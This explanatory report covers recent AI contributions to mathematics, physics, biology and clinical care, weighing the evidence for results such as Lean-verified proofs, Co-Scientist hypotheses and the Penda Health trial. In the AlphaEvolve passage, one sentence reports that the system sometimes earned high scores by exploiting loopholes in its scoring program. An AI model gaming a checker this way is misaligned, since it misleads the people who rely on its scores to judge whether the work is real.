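2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs so far and shows them, with their scores, to a general language model, Google's Gemini.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
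4. The checker runs each new program and scores it.
5. The best and most varied programs go into a database, and the cycle repeats.

One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions, but nobody knows it in 11. The score is the number of spheres, and the checker rejects any arrangement in which two overlap. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous best.

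AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are tables of numbers used throughout computing, with 48 multiplications. The usual method for 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes 7. Applying his method twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. The saving compounds for larger matrices, which can be treated as 4 × 4 matrices whose entries are themselves matrices. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has five such levels, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so AlphaEvolve's method needs about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Extra additions may cancel the gain in practice.

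Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, tried it on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and improved on it for about 20 percent. They also report that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, used in Google's data centres, recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

The method works only where a program can score answers, and the improvements it finds are not necessarily the best possible. The scoring program must also be well written. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it sometimes got high scores by exploiting loopholes in that program.

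### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and AI companies often use them as tests. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions in published papers he didn't know about. Finding those solutions was still useful work.

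Later claims are better supported. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system combining language models with Lean solved nine open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. Lean's checks make the proofs trustworthy, but a problem's age is weak evidence of its difficulty. Tao has pointed out that many of the more obscure Erdős problems have received little attention and turn out to have fairly simple solutions.

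Another OpenAI model disproved a much better-known Erdős conjecture from 1946, and the company released the disproof in May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already inspired further work.

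Companies usually publish their successes, so a test with a fixed list of problems better shows how often models fail. The research group Epoch AI chose 68 open problems for its FrontierMath Erdős set, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within a fixed budget.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems. That is higher than Astra's 3 percent on Epoch's set, but the problems and budgets differed, and OpenAI also counts partial progress. Epoch's set also has only 68 problems, so chance alone could account for much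 of the gap.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt. It did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its own advisory group had recommended disclosing such details. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who regards the single-agent claims as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs. Their correctness is a separate question, which a computer can help to answer for the many proofs that OpenAI has put into Lean.

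OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a claimed disproof of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which concerns puzzles whose conditions each involve at most three true-or-false variables. The hypothesis holds that the time any algorithm needs to solve them grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, were to lead an independent review with Ryan Williams. If the disproof holds, many claims about the limits of algorithms lose their basis. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that it would not provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

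Another of the three concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's model produced a proof that the theory is mathematically consistent, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which its members said they did not fully understand.

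### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as mathematicians expect. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics.

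On 20 November he released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day. They used two separate tools to confirm that it proves the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland repeated the checks and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

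IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

This table gives the latest reported status of the main results as of early December 2026.

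| Result | Formal check | Expert check |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Erdős problems | Verified in Lean | Not reported |
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | Verified in Lean | Written paper still under study |
| Riemann hypothesis | Verified in Lean and by other checkers | Statement confirmed, argument not yet understood |
| Yang–Mills, first half | Lean proof | Statement confirmed by five physicists |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean proof public | Under review in late October |
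| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Many in Lean | Mostly unchecked |
| Quantum gravity preprint | None | Disputed |

### A disputed theory of quantum gravity

Physics has no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a theory describes the real world. The difficulty became obvious on 25 November, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity. Physicists have tried for about a century to reconcile Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. Chandrasekaran says he worked intensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process.

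The preprint builds a quantum theory from the paths that light can take through empty space. A calculation that usually gives infinity has a finite answer in this theory. РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* reports that the theory also reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, and a correction to it that another physicist had derived by a different method. The theory covers only space without matter.

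In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) argues that the preprint doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. For example, its argument that it recovers Einstein's theory at large scales relies on a mathematical object it never constructs. It also takes as an axiom a symmetry that such a theory needs, without showing that its axioms are consistent. Oppenheim had Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the preprint against each. They listed 21 and judged that the preprint solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim didn't check every detail of the agents' work, and he has a rival theory of his own, but his objections are specific enough for other physicists to test.

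The mathematician Peter Woit called the preprint a publicity stunt, and the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said it contains no testable hypotheses. But the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri said it contains an enormous amount of work that would have taken years before AI, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. In a post reproduced in Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised Chandrasekaran's confidence and courage without endorsing the theory.

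The critics have the better case so far. Kajuri's point is about how much work AI can do, and it could hold even if the theory is wrong. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains that even a flawless derivation would not be enough to establish the theory. Einstein's theory accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted it to predict something new. It predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers tested this during an eclipse in 1919. Chandrasekaran's theory has not yet faced such a test.

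### Would mathematicians have found these results anyway?

The mathematicians best placed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem without AI were Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid, who had developed the strategy behind OpenAI's proof largely without it. By 2023 they had shown that a fluid without friction can reach infinite speed under a force that is not smooth. The prize problem required friction and a smooth force. They might have solved it within a few years, though nobody can know. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced closely related results 12 hours before OpenAI did, but they had used several AI models, so their success is poor evidence of what mathematicians would have done without AI.

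Scientific American reports that experts found that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten results from August also used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on these problems for at least a decade. The proofs may still be new, but other people were closer to them than OpenAI suggested.

The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. But there was only one, and the problem stayed open for decades. The fact that people could in principle have finished the proof without AI does little to reduce AI's contribution if nobody was going to do so.

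The Riemann hypothesis seems to be the strongest case for a large counterfactual contribution, because generations of experts had failed to prove it. However, IBTimes Australia reports that a rival human proof was announced on the same day. If that proof is correct, Claude's counterfactual contribution would be very small, but many earlier claimed proofs have failed.

Some of these results have already been useful. Weeks after AlphaEvolve's matrix method appeared, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that avoids the complex numbers the original used. The Riemann proof should matter more, because it also covers related functions, and many theorems in number theory assume this generalised hypothesis. For example, Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers always gives the right answer if the generalised hypothesis is true. Programmers already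 had reliable tests, so the proof's benefit there is certainty.

Other results are mainly firsts. Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich thought the progress on the Riemann hypothesis in OpenAI's October manuscripts deserved an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Within seven weeks, Alpöge announced a proof of the whole hypothesis.

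More than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics. They have a point, because mathematicians value a proof partly for the ideas it gives them, and nobody can yet draw many ideas from the Riemann proof's 17 million lines of code. Mathematicians are now trying to write shorter explanations of the proof, which could recover much of that value.

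### How much depended on the newest models?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from AlphaEvolve's developers. FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, worked similarly but used an older, smaller language model and needed millions of proposals from it, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands. AlphaEvolve did worse on both the matrix and sphere problems with only a small model.

For the famous problems, it is much harder to compare the newer model with older ones. OpenAI describes the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but its announcement gives no result for Astra on the same problem. The company also spent far more than usual. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. About 130 billion of those tokens were used for the Navier–Stokes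 work. The August results took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An older model with the same budget and thousands of agents might have done better than its usual results suggest.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, compared models directly on the simpler task of working out a scientific law from simulated experiments. They took relations from 24 families of problems in recent papers and altered them so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Each model made 72 attempts. These are the numbers of times two OpenAI models recovered the exact law.

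| | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Given a fixed set of observations | 6 of 72 | 7 of 72 |
| Choosing its own experiments | 1 of 72 | 12 of 72 |

The newer model was hardly better at explaining data it was given, but much better at deciding what to test. Terra was only one of three versions of GPT-5.6, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap between generations. Both models failed most of the time.

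General language models, usually working as agents, produced all of these results. The Lean-verified proofs have reached the second grade of evidence, independent confirmation. So have AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions, because anyone can recheck them. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule has reached the third grade, routine use, by Google's own account. The quantum gravity preprint has not yet reached any grade.

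## General language models in biology and patient care

In laboratories, general language models propose untested ideas, and in clinics they help staff apply what doctors already know. No program can check their answers in either setting the way Lean checks mathematical proofs, so people have to find out from experiments or patient outcomes whether an answer was right.

### How Co-Scientist produces hypotheses

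Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that all run on Gemini but have different instructions. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the process as a tournament in which hypotheses compete and the system keeps revising the strongest.

1. A scientist describes the research goal in ordinary language.
2. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
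3. Another reviews them, looking for errors, weak evidence and ideas that someone has already published.
4. A third compares the hypotheses in pairs, sometimes by staging a debate, and picks a winner.
5. A fourth combines or rewrites the best ones, and the new versions enter the tournament.
6. People read the top of the ranking and choose a few ideas to test.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess organisations developed to rank players. If two hypotheses have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

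P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76 percent of the time. If it loses, it drops more points than it would have against a hypothesis with the same rating. The ratings show only which arguments a language model rates as stronger. A false hypothesis can rank first if it is well argued, so the last step matters most.

### Three laboratory tests

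*Nature* published results for Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, on 19 May 2026, Nature Asia reported. Google's team had tried Co-Scientist on three biomedical problems.

The easiest task was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of its suggestions, such as the cancer drug binimetinib, already had laboratory evidence supporting them. Others, such as the experimental compound KIRA6, were new for this disease. Several of the suggested compounds slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in dishes. This is an early result, because many compounds can do that without ever helping a patient.

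Co-Scientist and an expert each chose drugs to test against liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs from his own reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and also promoted the regrowth of liver cells. The comparison is very small. If the five drugs had been divided between them at random, both effective ones would have been on Co-Scientist's list 30 percent of the time.

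The third problem attracted the most attention. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade studying parasitic DNA that spreads antibiotic resistance and occurs in many species of bacteria. They had found that the DNA builds its own protein shell but takes tails from viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a virus can enter, so the DNA can reach new hosts by using different tails. The team had not yet published this finding when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Two days later, it returned five ranked explanations, with his team's answer first.

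Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that Penadés chose the question because his team had already explored it. This let him check the answer, but it also weakens the test. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Co-Scientist received the team's research question, introduction and list of references, and people who know an answer may write an introduction that points toward it. The team had also reported in 2023 that this family of DNA takes its tails from viruses, so the remaining step was to propose that the tails come from viruses of several species. Maria Liakata, a language-processing researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the study more of a showcase.

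The objection makes the achievement smaller but not worthless, because a scientist given the right idea at the start might have saved years. However, she would also have been given four other ideas, and would still have needed experiments to find out which was right.

### Robin

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also helps to analyse experiments. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, while a third, Finch, interprets laboratory data and proposes follow-up experiments, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

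FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and proposed drugs that might do so. People tested these drugs on cells and gave the data to Finch. Robin then used the analysis to choose more drugs. One of them, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, worked better in the cell tests than the first ones. Robin also suggested experiments that pointed to possible new drug targets. Nature Asia notes that any such treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

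*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns that a hypothesis ready for testing can be mistaken for a broader discovery. That warning applies to Robin, whose result is a promising use for a known drug, based on evidence from cells.

### The Claude enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are *reverse transcriptases*, which read a strand of RNA and make DNA with the matching sequence. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude agents five examples and asked them to search huge DNA databases for interesting new ones.

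About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They picked out 3,500, then narrowed these to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent found that the gene for an odd-looking enzyme sat next to a gene for an unknown protein and a row of short, repeated sequences. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic estimates that such a search would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

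Anthropic named the enzymes *array-associated reverse transcriptases*, or ARTs. Its staff did the laboratory work, and their first experiments suggest that the system might be programmable, like CRISPR. Nobody knows yet what ARTs do. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, found the results very interesting but said they do not demonstrate gene editing.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had told Claude about them, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

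| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Mestre finds the enzymes in jumbo phages |
| 2023 | A company he advised files for a patent that includes them; Anthropic releases Claude |
| By about September 2025 | His group identifies the repeated RNA genes beside the enzymes |
| September 2026 | Anthropic announces its discovery |

Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. His group had also shared unpublished findings from its analysis of public data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Claude's agents later used. He suspects that Anthropic trained later models on this material, but says he cannot be sure and that coincidences happen.

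Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. It also said it knew of no published description of the ART system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, but claims credit for recognising the repeats and the nearby protein as parts of one system. Mestre says his group had already done that too.

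### What would settle the question

The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that support Mestre's account of his own research. They are good evidence that he reached the result first, but they can't show how Claude reached it. Three other kinds of evidence would help answer that question.

Anthropic has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so it is unclear how much of the work was left to Claude. Claude had nearly all of the work to do if the request was to look for interesting enzymes, but a request to look for repeats beside enzymes in jumbo phages would have given away most of the answer. The full search log would show the instructions, which leads the agents dropped, and whether anyone intervened.

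Anthropic could test Mestre's suspicion by repeating the search with an older version of Claude whose training data ended before he shared his drafts. The drafts could not have influenced that version, so if it found the same system, his suspicion would be much weaker.

*Prior knowledge.* Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so the 2023 application could have entered the training data through public sources, even if Anthropic never trained on a user's conversation. Outside researchers could ask Claude about the enzymes without giving it the databases. If it described the repeats, it must have learned about them in training. Failing to describe them would be weaker evidence that it had not, because models do not always recall what they have learned when asked.

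The question of copying matters less for estimating Claude's counterfactual contribution than for assigning credit. Mestre's group was already writing up the enzymes, so other scientists would probably have read about them fairly soon. Claude brought the news forward by perhaps months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that several groups were searching for related systems. If Claude's search was independent, though, it is good evidence that agents could find similar systems that nobody is studying yet.

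### Agents compared with experts

A few successes don't show how often such systems fail. Stanford HAI's 2026 survey found that the best AI agents scored only about half as well as experts with PhDs on complex research tasks.

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, found that models do worse on questions tied to research projects than on standalone science questions. Experts broke real projects into smaller tasks and prepared 1,125 questions about them. The best models scored 71 percent in biology, 75 percent in materials science, and 60 percent in both chemistry and physics. GPT-5 scored 86 percent on GPQA, a well-known set of difficult science questions not tied to a project.

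Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. GPT-5 scored 85 percent at planning how to make a molecule but 23 percent at working out a molecule's structure from magnetic resonance data. A chemist who relied on it for both could easily make the wrong substance without noticing. Asking several models offers only limited protection, because leading models from four companies often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. But Song and colleagues found that models could do well on whole projects despite low scores on some of the tasks involved, perhaps because a search can succeed by luck or by trying many routes.

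Song and colleagues saw little improvement from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, or from giving GPT-5 more time to reason. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results probably understate what the best models can do now. In July 2026, Google DeepMind wrote that leading models outperform human experts on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra was much better than one of its predecessors at choosing experiments in the simulations described in the previous section. But these tests all have known answers. No one appears to have repeated Stanford HAI's comparison with experts using the newest models, so it is unclear how much of the gap between models and experts remains in open-ended research.

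### Why slow experiments matter

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries came in areas where checking is relatively fast. Laboratory tests are slower than proof checkers, and they also sometimes give wrong results.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 ideas and 10 are right. A proof checker would pick out exactly those 10, but a typical biological test might detect 80 percent of the right ideas and wrongly pass 5 percent of the others. It would pass 8 right ideas and about 50 wrong ones, so only 14 percent of the apparent successes would be real. At one test per working day, testing all 1,000 ideas would take about four years.

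Now suppose the agent ranks its ideas so well that all 10 right ones are among the top 50. Testing only those 50 takes ten weeks, and 8 right ideas and 2 wrong ones pass. Good judgement about what to test therefore matters far more in biology than in mathematics, where a user can check everything.

Biomedical research is harder for a model to learn than mathematics, where a developer can train it on millions of proofs that a computer has marked right or wrong. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical agents have to learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. Each test is slow and costly, and gives only part of the answer. Robotic laboratories can provide more feedback, but Google DeepMind notes that they are expensive and suit only some fields, and that cells still need time to grow. A model's written reports can also be hard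 to check. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of Co-Scientist, says a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report, and it may take an expert to spot it.

### Simulated patients

Medical advice is easier to test than a new hypothesis because researchers can write imaginary cases with known answers. In a 2025 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage each patient. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those using only conventional resources.

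Ordinary people may gain less. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what might be wrong in medical scenarios and where to seek help. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, and did no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. The people consulting models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answers. High scores on written cases are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will help the public, although newer models may ask better questions.

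### Trials with real patients

Xinge Tao and colleagues tested a chatbot in a trial with about 2,000 patients in China. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a summary for the doctor. Consultations with the specialist averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot and 4.4 minutes when they had not, and doctors thought care was better coordinated. The main results were about time and coordination, not whether patients got healthier.

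The best evidence on how general language models affect patients' health comes from Kenya. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see *clinical officers*, practitioners with a three-year diploma, rather than doctors. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and comment on the diagnosis and treatment. The officer decides whether to follow the advice.

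Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that Penda and OpenAI first studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. It estimates that using the tool throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. But a patient can recover despite an error, so the study did not establish whether the tool improved patients' health.

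Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
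| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 | 17 |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After adjusting for clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about 5 failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures to 1 more, so the trial did not show a benefit.

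The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. About 98 percent of patients did well without the tool, so the tool had few failures to prevent. The researchers calculated that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

Staff also often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72 percent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice, but better advice alone would not make staff act on it.

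With the tool, the odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74 percent higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 percent higher. Reviewers judged both from the notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping rather than better care. The researchers found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

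### The value of known medicine

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says she would have missed the problem on any other day and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

The tool helped in that clinic by bringing what cardiologists have long known about such sounds to a place without a cardiologist, not by discovering anything new. Once made, a discovery can help every later patient, but someone else might have made it soon afterwards. Advice has to reach each patient separately, so its total value depends on how many people receive it and who would otherwise have advised them. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, so in many clinics the alternative to AI advice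 is no second opinion.

Even a small effect could be worthwhile at that scale. The model cost 4 cents per patient in the trial, and average spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. If the estimate of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, preventing each failure would cost $8 in model fees, before the cost of building and supporting the software. The benefit might be larger in rural or public clinics, because Penda already audits its care and the trial's clinics were all urban.

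General language models, usually working as agents, produced the research ideas in this section. Partner laboratories have confirmed some of Co-Scientist's suggestions in cells, which comes close to the second grade, independent confirmation. Robin's evidence comes from its own developers. Mestre's research independently supports the existence of the ART pattern but not any use for it. AI Consult has reached the third grade, routine use, but the trial that could have raised it to the fourth did not find a measurable benefit to patients.

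## Systems that combine general and narrow models

Many recent scientific systems have both general and narrow parts. A developer can train a general model further on data from one science, have it operate narrow tools, or have it write the code for a new narrow model. A pause in frontier training would allow all three, but the general part would largely stop improving. How much scientific progress this would forgo depends on how much each system relies on its general part.

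### A language model trained on cells

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, which predicts how the genes in a human cell will respond to a drug, an immune signal or a genetic change. The developers adapted it from Gemma 4 E4B, a small, open, general-purpose language model, by training it on more than 564 million profiles, each recording how active the genes in a single cell were. Google's *CellGemma* describes how the model makes a prediction.

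1. *Describe the cell.* The cell's active genes go into a list, in order of activity. Language models normally break unfamiliar gene names into fragments, so the developers added nearly 20,000 new tokens, one for each gene.
2. *Describe the treatment.* For a drug, the model takes in the molecular structure. For a gene or an immune signal, it takes in the network of proteins around the target.
3. *Predict the difference.* The model lists the genes whose activity will rise or fall compared with the average response.

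If most treatments raise a stress gene's activity by 3 units and one drug raises it by 5, CellGemma has to predict only the extra 2.

The average response is a surprisingly strong baseline. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results as contradictory on whether large models beat such simple methods at all. MeteoWeb's *CellGemma di Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49 percent of the recoverable signal, compared with 33 percent for the average and 31 percent for the best earlier model of similar breadth. Google's claim that CellGemma captures "nearly 50% more" signal than the average refers to the ratio of 49 to 33.

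### The thyroid cancer screen

In CAR T therapy, doctors engineer immune cells to recognise a protein on the surface of a patient's cancer cells. The treatment has worked well against some blood cancers, but cancer cells that display too little of the protein can escape. Google and the University of Pennsylvania looked for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that CAR T cells could find them. They used CellGemma to simulate the effects of 15,000 compounds and of switching off each of nearly 20,000 genes.

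The researchers then tested five compounds, none of which had appeared in CellGemma's training or test data, on three lines of thyroid cancer cells. Three of the compounds raised GPNMB. The best, NVP-BHG712, raised it in all three lines and helped CAR T cells kill the cancer in two of them. Marimastat and DMH-1 each raised it in only one line, and the other two compounds had no measurable effect, according to 72news.ru, which summarises a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt. CellGemma's genetic screen also pointed to the gene EPHA2. Silencing it had the same effect as NVP-BHG712, which suggests how the drug works.

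Only three of the five drugs worked, and only one worked in every cell line, so Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, overstated the result when he wrote that "those drugs worked", as NDTV Profit (2026) reported. The evidence comes entirely from cell cultures, in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

Three out of five is hard to judge without knowing what share of compounds would raise GPNMB. If 1 in 20 would, five chosen at random would do this well about 0.1 percent of the time, and if 1 in 4 would, about 10 percent of the time. A better test would also have had an expert choose five drugs, as Gary Peltz chose two in the liver study of Co-Scientist, because researchers without CellGemma would have started with drugs for genes they know well.

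General models had already helped to choose GPNMB as the target. Penn Medicine's *AI framework aids target discovery for CAR T cell therapy* (2026) describes how researchers ranked more than 10,000 possible targets using public data on skin cancer, then had several frontier language models nominate the best. They repeated this 1,000 times to reduce the effect of invented answers, and experts reviewed the short list. CAR T cells aimed at GPNMB, the top candidate, killed tumours in mice. The search took a few weeks at most, compared with months or years by hand. The method does not depend on a particular language model, so researchers could keep using it with today's models during a pause.

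### What Gemma added

Google and Yale University released CellGemma's predecessor, Cell2Sentence-Scale, in October 2025. It had 27 billion parameters and was trained on data from over 57 million human and mouse cells, according to Featherless AI's *C2S Scale Gemma 2 27B*. Azizi and Perozzi (2025), in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, explain that many tumours escape the immune system because they display too few *antigens*, the molecules that immune cells recognise. The team wanted a drug that would increase antigen display only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present.

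Cell2Sentence-Scale simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that immune context and picked out silmitasertib. In laboratory tests on a type of cell absent from the model's training data, the drug alone had no effect on the display, and a low dose of interferon had a modest effect. Together they increased the display by about 50 percent. Azizi and Perozzi attribute the model's success to its size, because Google's smaller models could not solve the problem.

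CellGemma weakens the case for using larger models. It is a sixth as large as Cell2Sentence-Scale, but it was trained on about ten times as many cells and to predict a better-chosen quantity. But the two models were given different tasks, and CellGemma also started from a newer version of Gemma, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

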